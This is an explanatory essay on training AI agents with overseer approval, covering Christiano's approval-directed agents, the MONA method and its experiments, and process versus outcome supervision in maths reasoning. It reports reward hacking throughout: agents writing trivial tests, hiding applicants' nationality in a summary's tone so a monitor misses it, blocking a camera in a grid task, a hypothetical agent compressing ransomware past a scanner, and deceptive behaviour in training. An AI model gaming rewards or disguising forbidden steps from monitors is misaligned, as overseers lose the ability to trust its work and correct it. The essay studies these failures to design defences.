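Developers can use approval to train an AI system as well as to decide whether a particular plan goes ahead. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned a high one. If the reward depends only on the result, such as money earned or tests passed, the agent may reach a good result by steps that nobody would accept. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking.

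In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware. Its developers would probably notice, because they would scan outgoing code. But if they also lowered the reward whenever the scanner found something, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it.

The alternative is to reward each action for how good it looks in advance to an overseer who understands the job. Even an overseer who had never thought about scanners would have no reason to rate a compressed file above an ordinary one. One objection is that overseers are often poor at predicting which plans will succeed, so they may also be poor teachers.

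### Approval-directed agents

In a 2014 essay that also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an agent could choose its actions by predicting how much an overseer would approve of them. The agent estimates the rating the overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the agent relies on predicted ratings, the overseer seldom has to rate anything, so one overseer can be responsible for many agents.

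A goal-directed agent playing chess chooses the move most likely to win, even if no human can see why the move is good. An approval-directed agent chooses the move its human overseer would rate highest, so it plays well only if both the agent and the overseer are good at chess. Christiano describes the quality of its decisions as limited by the less capable of the two.

That limit would make the idea useless for hard problems if Hugh had to judge alone and quickly. Christiano therefore proposes strengthening the overseer. Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude with assistants and powerful computers, or after far more thought than any real decision allows. Hugh can also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores rather than which move it makes. If each of a billion small decisions is sensible, the program can play much better than Hugh. Once one approval-directed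 agent works, it can help Hugh oversee a more capable one.

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes how a programmer could implement this. The system carries out 99% of its actions directly. For the other 1%, a second learning program decides whether to challenge the proposed action, and if it does, a person scores both the action and the challenge. The person can use other approval-directed assistants to look for faults. Christiano lists three conditions for this to work, which he hopes will hold but has not shown to hold: the agent can explain its actions nearly as well as it can choose them, a person with AI help can judge those explanations, and the agent cannot learn to win high scores for bad actions.

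How the overseer uses the rating scale also affects which action the agent chooses. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for stopping needlessly, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and stopping about 0.9, so Arthur stops. Scores for plans that an agent learns from should likewise reflect how bad a failure would be.

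Christiano also argues that an overseer can judge an action well without knowing how it will turn out. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To teach it to choose well, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the agent knows. By this standard, an overseer could be a good teacher even if many approved plans failed, as long as they failed because of facts that nobody could have known. But the overseer must know whatever the agent knows, which is hard when the agent has just read an entire codebase.

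Christiano expects mistakes in the setup to be fairly harmless. If the overseer were bored and rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work, and someone would notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would be more dangerous because it would have a reason to hide the mistake.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, doubted that approval-directed agents would be so forgiving. An agent that learns to predict people might settle on a general rule, such as "people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility", meaning the total value of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. To apply the rule, the agent would need a theory of what people value, and that theory would be slightly wrong. The action with the highest predicted approval could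 then be one that kills the user.

Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve of, so the dispute is about how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they do not approve of being killed. Christiano also thinks that most slightly wrong theories would still lead the agent to ask the user what to do, and the user could then correct it.

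Another commenter, Ryan Carey, accepted this for actions like the ones people normally take, but not for an agent that searches widely for the highest score. Suppose one action in a million is harmful but wrongly gets a top rating from the agent. The agent has a 0.01% chance of meeting such an action if it considers a hundred ordinary ones, but it will find about a thousand if it searches a billion. Picking the highest-rated of many plans has the same problem. Carey's objection is better than Yudkowsky's because it does not require the agent to make an absurd mistake about people in general. Christiano's reply works for obviously terrible acts but is less convincing for harmful acts that look ordinary, where a small error in predicted approval could be enough for the agent to choose them.

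### How MONA changes the reward

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Myopic training rewards each action only for its own immediate score. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks ahead when giving it.

Let $R_t$ be the reward for step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps, and $A_t$ the overseer's estimate of how much that step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA then train the agent to choose its action at step $t$ to maximize different sums (leaving out the discount that ordinary methods often apply to later rewards):

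$$\text{Ordinary: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_t + R_{t+1} + \dots + R_T\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; R_t + A_t$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an action solely because it makes a large reward possible ten steps later, but MONA doesn't reward the action for this unless the overseer can see that it helps.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's reward is the share of those tests that it passes. The agent can write thorough tests, which its program will pass 60% of the time, or trivial ones that any program would pass. The overseer scores trivial tests slightly lower but doesn't notice that they guarantee the program full reward.

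| Tests | Overseer's score | Reward for the program | Ordinary total for writing these tests | MONA reward for writing these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests unless the overseer scores them at least 0.40 below the thorough ones, which is enough to cancel the whole later gain. MONA favours the thorough tests if the overseer scores them even slightly higher, so the overseer does not have to understand the trick or know how large the later gain would be.

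If the overseer gave both kinds of tests the same score, MONA would not train the agent to prefer either kind, and the agent could still write trivial tests out of habit or by chance. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that the agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, which does not rule out its finding a trick by accident.

### Three experiments

The first experiment put this example into practice. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, instructed to behave like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. A fixed copy of the same model gave approval by scoring whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The researchers measured the outcome with separate tests that the agent never saw.

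After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA agent on the tests it had written but lower on the hidden ones. Both agents had received the same scores for each step, so step-by-step feedback alone did not prevent the agent from writing trivial tests. The agents behaved differently because MONA did not pass the program's reward back to the step in which the agent wrote the tests.

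Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests as well, since these were correct. Lindner, one of the method's developers, thought this was mainly because the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argued that a human overseer would also have a vague preference for comprehensive tests. This is plausible for ten identical tests but less so for subtler tricks.

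The second experiment used generated loan applications for which the right decision was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarized the application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The approval came from another copy of the model, which deducted points for any mention or hint of nationality.

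The MONA agent reached about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training did better, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet its penalties for mentioning nationality were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary. For one teacher, whose income was $355 above her expenses, it described the debt-to-income ratio as "very low" when she was Welsh, but warned of "very little disposable income" when she was English. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels and nothing else, the ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

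The approval probably contributed little here. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent with ordinary training still hid the nationality in its tone. The MONA agent was also never rewarded for writing a useful summary. According to Lindner, it could still make good decisions because the applications were short and it tended to repeat everything relevant. He would expect worse results with long applications and a word limit.

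The third experiment used a grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But each box earns a point, so an agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then putting both into the hole. For the approval, the researchers trained a second agent with a corrected reward until it delivered one box and stopped. The approval for a move was the future reward this second agent could expect afterwards. The second agent gains nothing from blocking the camera, so that move earns no extra approval.

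*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked on an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

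These three tests are small and show that MONA can work under favourable conditions. The researchers designed each one around a known trick, and in the grid test they had to solve the task properly before they could produce the approval. They also tried a fourth test, in which two agents could collude in auctions, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so the test could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

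### When results leak into approval

Basing approval on what happens next can make the approval worse. In a version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a fixed decision-maker and rewarded the agent according to whether the resulting decision was correct, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. The agent learned to write negative summaries for English applicants so that the decision-maker rejected them. Nationality therefore influenced the decisions again, even though the training was still myopic.

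Anyone who uses approval both to choose plans and to train agents faces a conflict. Short pilots predict results far better than reading the plans does, but an agent rewarded for a pilot's result has a reason to exploit whatever the pilot measures badly. A developer could avoid much of this exploitation by using pilots to decide which plans to carry out but keeping their results out of the training reward.

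Good forecasts can have the same effect as real results. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market where traders bet on the agent's later reward. Some traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the agent will score well. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary.

Filan and Lindner worked out that this can go wrong when an overseer correctly foresees that a step will lead to a large reward but not how the agent will get it. Filan's example is an agent setting up a company that will clearly make money, though nobody has examined how. An overseer who does not foresee the reward gives the step no extra approval, and one who foresees that the agent will get it dishonestly will reject the step.

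Lindner thinks an overseer who imagines the future step by step is unlikely to foresee a reward without knowing where it comes from. This seems more likely when the overseer relies on a forecasting tool. The small predictor that Mule and colleagues trained was often right about which research idea would win, but its explanations were superficial. An overseer who approved whichever plan such a tool ranked highest would foresee the reward but not know its source.

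The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. Filan recalls the example of an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without realizing that the book will be propaganda. Lindner concedes that an agent that already plans this far ahead could earn high approval. The claim for MONA is that training is unlikely to produce such an agent, because it gives no extra reward for early steps that make later deception possible. Nobody has tested that claim on an agent capable of planning this far ahead.

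### What the overseer's limits cost

With a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA can do better than the overseer would alone. Suppose the approval for each action is the exact future reward an expert would collect by taking over afterwards. The agent then picks the next step that would be best if the expert then finished the job. The expert's own next step is one of the options, so the agent can never do worse than the expert, and it does better whenever it finds an improvement.

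An AI trained to take actions an overseer approves of will not learn a step whose benefit no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less clear, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. Overseers may recognize many good moves that they would never have thought of.

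Lindner hopes that the same is true of research, since evaluating a proposal may be easier than coming up with one. But the Stanford execution study found almost no correlation between experts' ratings of proposals and the finished projects' scores. If that is typical, training a model on such ratings would teach it to write proposals that experts like, with little effect on how well the research turns out.

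Developers can rely less on the overseer by letting each reward also reinforce the actions a few steps before it. In the grid, lengthening this horizon helped the agent make up for inaccurate approval, but beyond a certain length the agent discovered the trick with the camera. Even when the approval contained a lot of random noise, the agent did the job properly at some horizons. Lindner puts the safe range at roughly 5 to 15 steps, but in a real task nobody would know where the range ends.

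A longer horizon can make an agent perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a choice between two routes. In numbers like those Lindner uses to explain it, one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and then 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first route and ends up with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, picks the second route and ends up with −91.

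MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding experiment, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, which is not part of MONA. An agent can also win approval by flattering the overseer or making a bad step sound good, and training for approval can make the overseer's judgments less accurate.

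More can go wrong in a longer step. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour rather than a day and then judging whether its approach is sound. The step should be as long as possible without giving the agent time to do catastrophic harm or set up something people could not undo. This rule is sensible, but it requires developers to know what the agent can do in an hour, which changes with each new model.

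Finally, an agent with myopic training may still plan ahead because it picked up long-term aims before this training began. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes another possibility, in which an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or in real use behaves deceptively because the expected gain outweighs the loss.

### Replacing perfect approval with learned approval

Heath's study seems to be the only published extension of the MONA experiments, and no one appears to have independently repeated the two language-model experiments. Heath replaced the grid's perfect approval with something closer to what a real developer would have. Two simple statistical models, trained on examples, estimated the probability that a move belonged to good behaviour and the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the difference between these probabilities.

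The best of these agents never cheated by blocking the camera and scoring twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. This agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to cheat. The result therefore does not show that imperfect approval is either safe or useless.

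A realistic test would be more informative. Developers would try to build the best coding or research agent they can and compare the two kinds of training. Lindner said he most wanted this follow-up, and thought better models had made it much easier than when the MONA project began. Filan proposed a cheaper experiment: training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. This would directly measure how much an agent can gain from an overseer weaker than itself.

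In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for AI systems whose reward hacking people would miss. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Predicting success and recognizing unacceptable steps

If approval is nearly uncorrelated with outcomes, training on it will not make an agent much more successful. By the formula for picking the best of many plans, raising the average approval of an agent's plans by two standard deviations improves their average outcome by 0.04 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.02, as in the Stanford study. If the correlation is 0.5, the average outcome improves by one standard deviation.

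The grid experiment is consistent with this. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided the trick better than an agent with very noisy approval. When approval was useless, the agent mostly did the task badly rather than using the trick.

But an overseer can judge more than whether a plan will succeed. Some steps are unacceptable even if they work, such as deleting a colleague's data to free up space. An overseer can often recognize such steps just by reading the plan, whereas predicting success requires knowing how software, customers or nature will respond. An overseer who is bad at predicting success can therefore still be good at recognizing unacceptable steps.

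Suppose that 10 of every 100 plans contain an unacceptable step, and that these plans succeed by cheating 90% of the time, where success means a good measured result. The other plans succeed 50% of the time. The overseer approves 10% of the unacceptable plans and 80% of the acceptable ones, regardless of whether they will succeed. Only one of the 73 approved plans then contains an unacceptable step. But 51% of the approved plans succeed, compared with 63% of the 27 rejected ones, so the correlation between approval and success is −0.11. Judged by that correlation alone, the overseer would seem worse than approving plans at random.

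Suppose a developer trains the agent in rounds. In each round, the developer keeps either the plans with good results or the plans the overseer approved. The agent then proposes acceptable and unacceptable plans in the same proportions as among the plans the developer kept.

| Rounds of training | Trained on results: unacceptable plans | Trained on results: measured success | Trained on approval: unacceptable plans | Trained on approval: measured success |
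|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54% | 10% | 54% |
| 1 | 17% | 57% | 1.4% | 51% |
| 3 | 39% | 66% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 77% | under 0.001% | 50% |

Training on results steadily improves the measured result, but only through cheating. Training on approval makes the measured result slightly worse and removes nearly all the unacceptable plans. In a real task, some acceptable plans would be better than others, and training on results would find those too. A developer gives up that benefit by using an overseer who can't predict success.

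The protection depends on how well the overseer recognizes unacceptable steps. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. An overseer who did no better, and who approved 97% of acceptable plans, would reduce the share of unacceptable plans only from 10% to about 6% after five rounds. An overseer who could not recognize them at all would leave the share at 10%, still far below the 68% from training on results. The worst case is an overseer who prefers unacceptable plans. One who approved 90% of those and 80% of the others would raise the share to 17%.

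Random errors in approval are thus much less dangerous than a consistent preference for the wrong thing, as Lindner also argues. To avoid both problems during training, developers can let overseers take their time, have several people rate the same step, or add an automated check. People approving live commands lack these options.

Rewarding an agent for results while penalizing unacceptable steps can teach it to hide those steps. In the loan experiment, the agent with ordinary training faced such a penalty but almost never incurred it, because it had learned to use nationality in a form that the monitor did not recognize. Under ordinary training, an agent gains by disguising a forbidden step as long as the step raises a later reward. With myopic training, it gains from the disguise only if the disguised step also looks more useful to the overseer.

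Developers should ask overseers to judge separately whether any step in a plan is unacceptable and how likely the plan is to succeed. Developers can test the first judgment by planting faults in plans, but they can test the second only by comparing it with the plans' outcomes. An overseer who is good at spotting unacceptable steps but bad at predicting success should be able to veto plans, but should have little influence over which of the remaining plans the agent learns to prefer.

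## Rewarding the steps or the result

In most kinds of work, someone has to carry out a plan to find out whether good steps lead to a good result. Maths is easier to study because a computer can check the final answer at once and a person can check every step. Researchers have therefore used maths problems to compare process supervision, which gives a model training feedback on each step, with outcome supervision, which gives it feedback only on the final result. MONA, which rewards each action partly according to an overseer's opinion of it, is a form of process supervision.

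### One solution with two sets of labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A language model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. Here is its solution, labelled in both ways:

| Step | Process label | Outcome label |
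|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | Correct |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Final answer: 12 | Incorrect | Correct |

Outcome supervision labels a whole solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. In process supervision, a person marks the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that makes a correct solution impossible unless it is undone. Every later step also counts as incorrect, even if the final answer is right.

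If every step is correct, including the last, the answer must be correct. An overseer who never misjudged a step would therefore never approve a wrong answer, but would reject right answers reached through flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Claude judged 2,000 solutions by a small maths model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with right answers. Suppose such a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. About 44 solutions are sound and right, 16 are flawed but right, and 40 are flawed and wrong. If an overseer approves only the sound ones, all the approved solutions and 29% of the rejected ones have the right answer, which gives a correlation of 0.72 between approval and outcome. In the Stanford study of research proposals, the correlation was close to zero.

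### Ought's argument for supervising process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organization building an AI research assistant, argued that developers should supervise process wherever they can. They were mainly concerned with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where results arrive too late to learn from or nobody can judge them. Developers can easily train a system to keep people watching videos because they see within minutes whether it worked, but they can't wait thirty years to find out whether a system's advice on vaccine policy was good. If developers train only on results, AI will become much better at tasks with quick, measurable results than at tasks like giving policy advice.

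Their other argument, which resembles the case for MONA, was that rewarding a system for steps that people understand and consider sound is safer, because the system then gains nothing from corrupting a measure of success.

Stuhlmüller and Byun pointed out that people already trust some plans without having seen similar ones succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the procedure for unfolding it well. But engineers understand such parts because they have tested many of them, so their trust in the process rests on earlier results. In a field with no such record, an overseer has little basis for calling a step sound.

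The approach also requires someone to divide a long task into short pieces that people can judge separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole on results had overtaken systems built from such pieces.

### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using primary-school maths word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of right answers whose reasoning people judged to contain at least one wrong step.

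The researchers trained some models to imitate solutions written by people, which they count as process supervision. They trained others on whichever of the models' own solutions reached the right answer. Each model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. In the table, an "answer scorer" is a reward model trained on final answers, and a "step scorer" is one trained on people's step labels.

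| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The type of training had little effect on how often the answer was right, but a larger effect on how often the reasoning was sound. The exact rates of reasoning errors are uncertain because raters disagreed about the steps. For the model in the first row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. They disagreed on nearly a quarter of the solutions, even though the problems were primary-school maths.

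The answer scorer was trained on final-answer labels, but it also learned something about steps. Its judgments matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for it than solving the problem. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

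A year later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a step scorer based on GPT-4. The scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

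The researchers used the scores only to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. The step scorer's choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both an answer scorer and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 problems from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the step scorer got 72.9% right, the answer scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

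This comparison was not entirely fair, because the two scorers learned from different solutions. People had mostly labelled wrong solutions that looked convincing, and a scorer learns more from these than from obvious failures. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step scorer replaced the human labellers and every small scorer learned from the same solutions. The scorers trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think that Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer errors because about 10,000 step labels were too few to show the advantage.

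Step labels probably help because they show where the mistake is. Most attempts at a hard problem fail somewhere, so a scorer learns little from a label that only marks the whole attempt as wrong.

### A correct step can lead nowhere

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 11. One first step is 7 − 5 = 2, which leaves 2, 2 and 11, and 2 × 11 + 2 = 24. Another is 2 + 5 = 7, which leaves 7, 7 and 11. The arithmetic is also correct, but no combination of 7, 7 and 11 makes 24.

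Both steps get the same label if a person judges only whether they are correct. They differ in value, the probability of reaching the right answer from that point:

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_t) = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t).$$

If a player finds the solution from 2, 2 and 11 in eight games out of ten, the first step has a value of 0.8 for that player, while the second step has a value of zero for every player.

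*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) shows that outcome supervision teaches a scorer to estimate the value of an unfinished solution, which is the probability that it will end correctly. The scorer learns by predicting from each unfinished solution whether the final answer will be right. If 30 of 100 training solutions that begin the same way end correctly, the prediction with the smallest squared error for that beginning is its value, 0.30.

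Yu and colleagues then used scorers to guide a model through the Game of 24. At each step the model proposed 20 continuations and kept the highest-scoring one. It solved 6.0% of the puzzles with a scorer trained on whether each step was correct, 76.7% with one trained on final answers, and 72.7% with one trained on whether each step was both correct and part of a real solution. Step-by-step feedback can therefore work well if the people giving it look ahead.

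The correctness scorer was much better at choosing among 20 finished solutions, solving 60.3% of the puzzles. A finished solution is right if it has no mistakes, but an unfinished one may have no mistakes and still have no way to reach a right answer.

The distinction between correct steps and helpful ones matters more in some tasks than in others. Labels for "correct" and labels for "correct and helpful" agreed only 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24, but 98.6% of the time on the primary-school problems, where guidance by correctness and guidance by value worked equally well.

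Finding mistakes and choosing the best solution can also be separate skills. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a scorer trained on people's step labels with one trained on estimates of value, made by having a model finish each partial solution eight times. The scorer trained on people's labels was much better at locating the first mistake (56.5 against 40.1 out of 100). But it was right slightly less often when choosing the best of eight solutions (64.9% against 65.9%), and a majority vote beat both scorers (66.2%).

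### The turn to checkable answers

Developers have since had great success rewarding only the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every step in a right solution gets the same credit, including any wrong steps.

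R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. It also solved 95.9% of the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had used as their test, with one attempt at each. These results show that a model can learn to reason very well without anyone approving its steps. Part of the improvement comes from a better starting model, so the results don't show that outcome supervision beats process supervision.

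DeepSeek had also tried step scorers and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people cannot label enough of them.
- The model in training learns to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer costs computing power and complicates the process.

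DeepSeek still found step scorers good for ranking finished answers, and it says its early failures don't prove the approach can't work. Its own method had drawbacks too. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable in the final model, R1, but slightly lowered performance. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result, DeepSeek relied on examples prepared by people and trained only briefly on learned rewards, because longer training led to reward hacking.

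Later comparisons are less favourable to rewarding answers alone. In the ablations of *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training purely on outcomes made models worse than before at abductive reasoning, which is inferring a likely explanation from observations. Giving the steps 20% of the reward weight restored the models' performance.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on primary-school problems with different mixtures of the two rewards. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. They measured how valid the reasoning was on only 45 questions, and not for every mixture.

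| Share of the reward based on steps | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported |
| None | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, although Palandye and colleagues write in their summary that it led to better reasoning. The model earned credit separately for each calculation that matched a known solution, and its solutions were often long and contradictory. The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might change the ranking of versions with similar results. More importantly, the experiment supports giving detailed, accurate feedback, but a program checked the steps, so it does not test whether a person's approval would have helped.

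### From maths problems to plans

The people who labelled steps in the two early experiments also had help that someone approving a plan doesn't get, since an approver must judge each step before the result is known. Uesato and colleagues showed their labellers a complete reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI gave theirs the correct final answer. Even so, OpenAI accepted only labellers who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

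Sound steps are also less closely tied to success in a plan than in a maths solution. A line of algebra is right or wrong when someone writes it, but a step such as "move the customer records on Sunday night" may depend on how another company's software behaves that Sunday. Suppose 50 of 100 plans contain only sound steps. Each of these plans has ten steps, and each step relies on a fact that nobody can check in advance and that holds 95% of the time. All ten facts hold for about 60% of these plans (0.95¹⁰), so 30 succeed. The other 50 plans contain a mistake, but the agent repairs it in 15 of them and succeeds. The correlation between having only sound steps and succeeding is then 0.30, compared with 0.72 in the maths example, and even an overseer who made no errors could not do better by judging soundness alone.

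This figure is invented, but in the study of six everyday tasks, the researchers' own plan ratings also correlated only loosely with correct execution (0.40).

A loose link between steps and results also makes outcome supervision less informative. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained only to predict whether a solution is right must learn something about whether the steps are valid, if the result depends closely on the steps and the model can't guess the result from other clues. This helps explain why the answer scorer agreed so well with people's step labels. Plans often meet neither condition. An agent rewarded for results may learn that a careless step was good after a lucky success, or that a careful step was bad after an unlucky failure.

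Outside maths, bad steps can improve the measured result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction. A wrong step in a maths problem rarely helps to reach the right answer, so experiments on maths probably understate the harm of rewarding results alone.

However, an overseer can check some steps in a plan immediately, much like steps in a sum. For example, they can check whether a file exists, whether a dataset contains the necessary column or whether a command has the right syntax. The evidence from maths applies best to these steps. With the other steps, the overseer is forecasting their value and should expect to be wrong about as often as other forecasters.

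OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as positive, neutral or negative, where "neutral" meant reasonable but no closer to the answer. In an early phase they built solutions one step at a time, and some got stuck in endless neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". Similarly, every step of a plan can pass a check without the plan ever reaching its goal. This, like the Game of 24, suggests that approvers should ask what each step makes possible that was not possible before, as well as whether it is correct.

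### Choosing between the two kinds of feedback

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result is available, and process feedback otherwise. This rule needs more detail for plans, because the overseer may not be able to judge the steps well either.

| What the overseer can check | Feedback to rely on |
|---|---|
| The whole result, soon and reliably | The result, plus a veto on unacceptable steps |
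| Part of the result, as when tests cover only some of a feature | The result for that part and the steps for the rest |
| Results along the way | The result of each stage |
| Only the steps, in a field where sound plans usually succeed | The steps |
| Only the steps, with no record of how such plans turn out | A veto on unacceptable steps, with little weight on other preferences |

An overseer can test whether sound plans usually succeed by asking a colleague who doesn't know the results to review 50 plans that have already been carried out and mark any step that looks wrong. If 70% of the plans with no marked steps succeeded, compared with 40% of the others, the step judgments are useful. With 25 plans in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 13 points, so 50 plans are enough to detect a gap of 30 points but not one of 10.

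The choice also depends on how much work the labels take. Under the assumptions of *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a scorer needs 6.7 times fewer examples of a 20-step solution when it learns from step labels instead of final answers, and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also finds that the extra data needed for outcome supervision grows with the number of steps. But a 20-step solution may need 20 labels rather than one. By the first estimate, step labels take less work overall only if checking one result takes more than three times as much work as checking one step (20/6.7 ≈ 3). Checking a maths answer with a program takes almost no work, which favours outcome supervision. Carrying out a research proposal takes about a hundred hours, which favours judging its steps, provided those judgments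 have some power to predict the outcome.

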